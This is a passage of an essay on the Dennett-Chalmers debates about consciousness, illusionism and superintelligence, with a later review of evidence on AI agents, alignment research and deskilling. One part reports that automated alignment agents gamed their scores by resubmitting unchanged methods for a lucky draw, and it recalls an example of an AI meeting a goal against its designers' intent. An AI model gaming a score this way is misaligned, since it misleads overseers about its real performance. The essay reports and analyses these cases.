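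Harnad agreed that there cannot be zombies, but asked how and why there cannot, which Dennett's analogies do not address. Until someone explains why a pinch hurts, Harnad wrote, "the game's not won". Biologists can answer the parallel question about life by showing in detail why something that grows, feeds and reproduces needs no further ingredient to be alive. In his account of his own foreboding and tears, Dennett promises that science can do the same for feelings.

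### Two questions about consciousness

Chalmers began his 2012 reply by saying that Dennett had misread the article, in which the further-fact view plays "only a marginal role". The view is marginal to the argument for an intelligence explosion, which concerns what machines can do. It matters more in the pages on uploading, since anyone deciding whether to move to a computer would want to know whether the upload would feel anything.

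Chalmers's main answer was that the two opinions Dennett found hard to combine are about different questions. One is whether consciousness depends on biology or on organisation, and the other is how consciousness relates to whatever it depends on. A kilogram of lead attracts other objects as strongly as a kilogram of gold, so gravity depends on mass and not on the kind of metal, but this doesn't show whether the law of gravity is basic or follows from something deeper. In the same way, consciousness might depend only on organisation, and the link between them might still be a law of nature that nobody could deduce from the physical facts. Chalmers complained that Dennett "has nothing to say about that distinction". If so, this is the largest gap in the commentary, because the distinction is enough to show that the two opinions are consistent.

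Richard Brown's commentary faced a related difficulty. Brown supposed that consciousness requires biology, so that a perfect simulation of a conscious person would not be conscious. He then argued that such a simulation, inside a perfectly simulated physical world, would be a zombie, a physical duplicate without consciousness. Chalmers answered that a simulated brain is made of silicon, not neurons, so it duplicates the person's organisation but not their physical make-up. A materialist who thinks that only biological brains are conscious can therefore accept unconscious simulations without accepting zombies.

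Chalmers said that fading and dancing qualia are strange but logically possible. His argument requires only that they don't happen in the actual world, where the laws of nature connect experience with organisation.

He then argued that Dennett's conclusion would not follow even if they were logically impossible. Let B be a conscious biological brain and S its silicon duplicate. At most, the replacement arguments establish the second line here:

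1. B and S have the same functional organisation.
2. If two systems have the same functional organisation, one is conscious if and only if the other is.
3. Therefore B is conscious if and only if S is.

Chalmers says there is an "epistemic gap" between a system's physical processes and consciousness if a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts about the system could not deduce that it is conscious. If line 2 is a truth of logic, then anyone who could deduce that B is conscious could also deduce that S is, and vice versa. That excludes two of the four possible combinations.

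| Gap for the biological brain? | Gap for the silicon brain? | Consistent with the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes (Dennett's view) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes (Chalmers's view) |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The argument works against people who think consciousness is more mysterious in a computer than in a brain, but it gives no reason to prefer Dennett's row to Chalmers's. As Chalmers put it, "type-A materialism in, type-A materialism out". To reach type-A materialism, Dennett would have to add that the physical facts about B already settle that B is conscious, which Chalmers denies. If line 2 is only a law of nature, as Chalmers believes, the argument supports Dennett even less, because nobody could deduce that law from the physical facts about either brain.

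This refutes the inference as Chalmers describes it, but does less to remove the suspicion behind it, that fading qualia seem absurd because experience is nothing more than the functions. Chalmers based his belief in a gap on what he called "very familiar" reasons, including the story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but not what it is like to see red. Dennett had long denied that she would learn anything when she left the room.

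Chalmers added that his case does not need zombies or logical possibility. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, another commentator, considered zombies "scientifically irrelevant" because nobody could ever observe that something was one, but he still thought there was a gap between physical processes and consciousness. He held that believing anyone else is conscious takes a leap of faith, and that machines that seem conscious almost certainly will be conscious. These views are very close to the combination that puzzled Dennett.

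### Faith, fame and Freud

Near the end of his commentary, Dennett turned from Chalmers's arguments to Chalmers himself and offered seven explanations for why Chalmers rejects type-A materialism. Chalmers summed them up as "faith, fame, Freud, and so on" and called them hopeless. He said he had nothing against psychoanalysis in philosophy, but that very many people, inside and outside philosophy, believe in the gap for the same reasons he does. They seem to include Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he described as "apparent archreductionists", people who might be expected to explain everything by its simpler physical parts.

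This reply is a good answer to any explanation that depends on Chalmers's own career or temperament, since Kurzweil did not become famous by defending the hard problem. It is weaker against an explanation such as faith, which could influence many people. The number of people who share an intuition also counts for little in this dispute, because Dennett shares it too and believes it is false. But Dennett's explanations had a problem even if they were accurate, because a wish for fame may lead someone to defend a true theory. Finding the motive behind a belief undermines it only if the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true.

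Chalmers also said that Dennett had misquoted him as saying that there was no point in presenting him with counterarguments because no argument could shake his intuition. Chalmers said that he very much likes counterarguments, but that they need to avoid begging the question "to get to first base". The difference matters because it would be fair to look for a psychological explanation if no argument could move someone, but a person who asks for a better argument should get one.

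Chalmers apologised for not citing Dennett's "Where Am I?" (1978) when he discussed uploading, though it had been "a significant influence". In that story, surgeons move Dennett's brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Technicians then build a computer that duplicates the brain's activity, and when Dennett flips a switch to hand control of his body from the brain to the computer, he notices no difference. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, published almost two decades later, also uses a switch between neurons and a duplicate, and the subject cannot tell when it is flipped. The story helps explain why Dennett liked the argument so much and was so surprised by how Chalmers used it.

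### Explaining the hunch

Chalmers conceded in 2012 that a deeper analysis might reveal "a very subtle mistake or illusion" that affects huge numbers of intelligent people. He said that Dennett had attempted such analyses in his more serious moments, and that he would like to see another.

The later exchange was largely about this possibility. Its subject was illusionism, the view that consciousness lacks the special qualities it seems to have, and that science's task is to explain why it seems to have them. Dennett complained in 2015 that people reduced his theory to the claim that consciousness is an illusion, asked whose illusion it could be, and dismissed it as self-refuting. He accepted that people see, suffer and remember, but denied that doing so involves anything extra that would be left over after science had explained all the functions. Tufts University's list of his work, *Publications*,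 includes a 2016 article whose title calls illusionism "the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness".

Chalmers took up the question himself in his 2018 paper *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. The meta-problem is to explain why people believe and say that there is a hard problem. Believing and saying are things people do, so this is one of the easy problems by Chalmers's own definition, and scientists can work on it whether or not they think Dennett is right. It is also a better question than the one Dennett asked in 2012, because an answer has to apply to Kurzweil, Pinker and Dennett himself as well as to Chalmers. Dennett's "Welcome to Strong Illusionism" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2019.

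A full solution to the meta-problem would be awkward for Chalmers. If physical processes in his brain completely explain why he says that consciousness is a further fact, then the same processes would lead his zombie twin to say so too and to write the same papers defending the claim. An illusionist takes this as a reason to stop trusting the hunch that consciousness is a further fact, since people would have it even if it were false. Chalmers answers that he has evidence the zombie lacks, namely his own experience, but Dennett would reply that the zombie says that as well.

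## What Dennett, Chalmers and the evidence have added since 2012

Dennett wrote only a few lines about the internet in 2012. Over the next eleven years he developed them into an argument about AI, and in 2019 he and Chalmers debated superintelligence in public.

Dennett worried at first about the internet itself. In *Living Without The Internet For A Couple Of Weeks* (2013), written for the website Edge, he pointed out that a poor teenager with a laptop could spend hours a day searching the world's networks for weak spots, at almost no cost and with little risk of punishment. He suggested nationwide "lifeboat drills", like those on cruise ships, to teach people how to cope with a long blackout. He admitted to "scant confidence" in his hunches about what would go wrong, and asked whether there were any experts. He sounded surer a year later. García (2014) reported in *El País* that Dennett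 had told the TED conference that the internet would fail, that panic would spread around the world, and that the task was to survive the first 48 hours.

### Clueless machines

An internet crash would be a disaster whether or not machines were intelligent, but Dennett connected the worry to AI in his 2015 essay on the singularity as an urban legend. The real danger, he wrote, was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". People hand over authority in small, sensible steps, such as using a calculator for long sums or checking train timetables on a phone instead of memorising them. His hardest case was medicine, where doctors would be morally obliged to use a system like IBM's Watson if it diagnosed better than any human, and a doctor who overruled it would invite a malpractice suit.

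Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over this kind of work, as long as people did not imagine that the machines understand more than they do and kept their own skills from wasting away. As machines improve, it becomes safer to trust them, but people have less reason to practise what the machines do for them. The diagnosis example is only about lost skill, because Dennett assumes that the machine is better than the doctor. His phrase about clueless machines therefore covers only the danger of trusting machines too much.

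Dennett proposed remedies in the last chapter of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes him as saying that the makers of systems that hide their "gaps of incompetence" should go to jail. Dennett also wanted the law to require software advertisements to list the product's known shortcomings, as drug advertisements list side effects. He still thought superintelligence was possible in principle but "orders of magnitude" harder to achieve than its enthusiasts claimed.

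WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), a commentary on an interview about the book, points out that humans have always depended on tools, so a breakdown of technology in any period would have forced people to reorganise their lives. This is a fair reply to the more apocalyptic versions of Dennett's warning, but the commentary supports his main point. If the power grid failed for good, people would be back in the nineteenth century without the skills people had then.

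The argument's slogan comes from Dennett's essay "What Can We Do?" (2019). In the version *Wired* published as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) wrote that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and that the great danger is failing to see the difference. He wanted governments to license the operators of powerful AI systems, as they license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, an operator would have to pass an inverted Turing test. In Turing's test, a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Dennett would test the operator, who acts as the judge and fails unless he or she can find the gaps in the machine's abilities.

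He also argued that nobody should ever build a conscious artificial agent, because nobody could trust its promises. A binding contract needs a penalty for breaking it. Locking up a machine barely inconveniences it, and dismantling it doesn't kill it if a copy of its software survives. Like Superman, it is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. This argument doesn't cover every case. Nobody can imprison a company, but companies still sign contracts because they have money to lose, and an artificial agent could have money too. Dennett allowed that designers could make an agent vulnerable by "special provision", but he thought somebody might later waive that provision.

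### The debate in Brooklyn

On 9 March 2019, more than 1,200 people came to Pioneer Works, an arts centre in Brooklyn, to hear Dennett and Chalmers discuss whether superintelligence is impossible. Brockman, the moderator, published the transcript as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019).

Chalmers began by saying that the minds of the hundred billion or so humans who have lived fill only the tiniest corner of the "space of possible minds". He said that machine learning and simulated evolution can explore more of it, but that the most powerful method will be AI systems that design other AI systems. He expected a human-level AI to be better than humans at designing AI "within a year or two", although in 2010 he had allowed decades for that step. He was more cautious about when human-level AI would arrive, saying that it would not come in the next twenty years but might come this century.

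Dennett said he agreed with almost all of this except the emphasis. He accepted that conscious AI is possible, since people are "robots made of robots made of robots" and engineers could in principle make them out of something else. But he compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible but which nobody will build, because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He had used a similar point against zombies in 2012, when it failed because Chalmers was not making a prediction. The point is relevant to conscious AI because the dispute is partly about whether anyone will build it.

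Chalmers called Dennett's picture of AI as a tool "a beautiful vision" but doubted that it was realistic. Navigation software used to suggest a route and leave the driving to a person, until Tesla added a button that let the car follow the route itself on motorways. Chalmers expected the same to happen with weapons, finance and science, because requiring human approval for each step slows everything down. Each small increase in a machine's autonomy can pay for itself, unlike a bridge across the Atlantic, which would be a single enormous expense. Dennett had made much the same point in 2015, writing that each step towards dependence "makes good local sense". His account of how people give up control therefore supports Chalmers's forecast.

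Dennett replied that if market pressure does lead to genuinely autonomous AI, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". That prospect is a reason to resist the pressure, but it is not evidence that people will succeed.

Some of the disagreement was about the word "autonomy". Dennett used it to mean free will, while Chalmers meant only that a system has a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and he doubted that this requires consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had sent in a question asking whether there was no middle ground between a tool and a conscious being, such as a program that pursues goals in the real world very competently and feels nothing. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. This weakens the contrast between tools and colleagues, since a program of Russell's kind could act on its own without being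 able to take responsibility for anything.

Dennett based his forecast on the size of the task. He estimated that Watson was a fraction of 1% of an intelligent, conscious AI, and said that turning it into an autonomous agent would take "many person-centuries of work". An industry with 10,000 researchers does a hundred person-centuries of work every year, so a task of that size is not prohibitive.

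### Machines that pass for people

Both men expected people to see consciousness in machines too easily. Dennett recalled Cog, a robot at MIT in the 1990s that was nowhere near conscious. When one of his teaching assistants shook its hand, the springiness of the arm made her scream "It's alive!" Chalmers mentioned research finding that whether a system had eyes best predicted whether people called it conscious.

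By 2023, chatbots could produce a similar effect with words alone. Dennett, who died in April 2024, published his last major warning in May 2023, in *The Atlantic*. The philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted long passages in *Dennett on AI*. He called "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass as human, "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He argued that democracy depends on informed consent, that counterfeit people can exploit fears and anxieties to talk citizens into almost anything, and that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He wanted to outlaw making them or passing them along, to require watermarks like the patterns that stop photocopiers from copying banknotes, and to hold companies liable for any misuse of their products.

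Some readers thought Dennett had undermined his own philosophy. He had argued for decades that a thing has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as if it had them helps to predict what it does, an approach he called the intentional stance. One reader asked on what grounds Dennett could call a chatbot a counterfeit if it is useful to treat it this way. Another correctly answered that Dennett had never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chess program has goals in Dennett's sense, but nobody is deceived unless someone passes it off as a human player.

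The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, questioned its comparison of fake people with counterfeit money. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) argued that counterfeit coins mainly hurt the ruler who collected taxes in them, and that states stopped hanging forgers once power passed to parliaments. He feared that an overreaction to fake people would produce a surveillance society. He also thought that Dennett's essay had failed to change the public discussion because it was competing with talk of human extinction, which is scarier and better funded. Dennett had complained about the same distraction in 2012, though Schliesser doesn't measure it.

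The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks events have proved Dennett right. He wrote three years later, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, that anyone with enough data can now fake another person's appearance for almost nothing. This supports Dennett's claim that counterfeits would be cheap and convincing. Dennett's larger claim, that counterfeits would lead people into "acquiescing to our own subjugation", needs evidence about how citizens respond to them.

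Chalmers was asking whether some of these systems might be conscious. At the debate he had said that talking to a machine would do most to convince him that it was conscious, especially if it wondered aloud whether another machine saw red the way it saw green. He made an exception for a machine that had learned to talk like this from a guidebook. Language models come close to that exception, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about experience. In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), Chalmers put the chance that the models of the time were conscious below 10%, but he thought one in five or higher was reasonable for more capable successors within a decade. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), which he wrote with nine others, urged companies to start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness.

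These estimates are judgements. According to *AI and Consciousness*, many leading experts see a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term, while others, including Ned Block and John Searle, have thought it far off, if possible at all. Dennett's proposed law doesn't depend on who is right, because a conscious machine that openly identified itself as a machine would not be a counterfeit person.

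### Paid work and alignment research

The best evidence on whether AI will remain a tool comes from tests that require it to finish a whole job. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 230 kept private for testing.

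Such a low score fitted Dennett's picture of AI as an adviser to a person who does the work. It also supported his warning about misplaced trust, because a client who gave every project to the best agent would nearly always have got unacceptable work. But the score describes the agents of October 2025, and comparisons between agents already showed steady improvement. A high score would make Chalmers's forecast of autonomous AI more likely. It would be weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since none of the index's example projects involves designing a better AI, and the index leaves out work that requires dealing with other people. The score could also rise tenfold without a tenfold rise in ability, because many projects may need roughly the same level of skill, and a modest improvement could bring them all within reach at once. The index depends on what human clients will accept,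 so it is open to Dennett's 2012 objection about human-centred measures, but it captures something people care about, as Chalmers said such a measure would.

Research on AI itself is closer to what Chalmers's argument requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

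The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model scores 0.4 on a test before training and 0.7 afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap, since (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The researchers combined the scores from several tests using a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall. This stopped the agents from succeeding by improving on only one test.

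The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the computer time for training, and the humans were paid $150. A price difference this large is the kind of incentive Chalmers had in mind in Brooklyn.

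In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The experiment resembles Good's explosion in that a machine improved a more capable machine, but Sonnet improved Opus's behavior, and Opus's greater capability came from Anthropic's earlier training. The result supports the claim that AI can do useful research on AI. It does not test the proportionality thesis, because nobody measured whether a more intelligent researcher produces a proportionately more intelligent successor.

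The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might give it a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery". In 2019 Chalmers had warned about systems that achieve their stated goal without doing what their designers intended, such as an AI that is told to make people happy and plasters smiles on their faces. Dennett's clueless machines fail because they understand too little, but these agents had worked out how they could score higher without earning it.

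### Research without a score

The agents could use a numerical score to check whether each idea had worked. Much research has no such score, and AI does worse there. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and a human researcher would score an estimated 77%. The margin of error is about ten points either way because there are so few pairs, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of practical work.

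The standard here is human opinion, and the researchers' estimated agreement before they discussed the proposals was only 53%, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. Six models used the literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals. These often matched the 2026 papers in topic and general method, but seldom in concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, above all on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which counts against the idea that the models were finding opportunities humans had missed.

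These results fit with the success of the alignment agents. An agent can try 150 ideas and keep the best when each trial takes half an hour, even if most are poor, but with six-month trials someone has to choose good ideas before testing them. How fast AI could improve AI therefore depends partly on how much of the work is quick to test. The uneven results also give some support to Block's suggestion that intelligence is a "bag of tricks", since models that lead on long practical tasks can perform close to chance when judging proposals. Chalmers's argument can still hold if the abilities that matter for designing AI improve together, but so far judgement has lagged behind.

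### Losing the skill

Dennett's prediction that people would lose skills to machines now has some direct evidence from medicine, the field he used as his hardest case. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

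The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after it was introduced. It covered months, so it can't show whether the loss is permanent or whether practice would reverse it. Still, the drop is what "use it or lose it" predicts, and it appeared quite quickly among trained specialists. It doesn't contradict Chalmers's argument. If anything, it strengthens his point about incentives, because a doctor who has become worse at working alone has more reason to leave the AI switched on.
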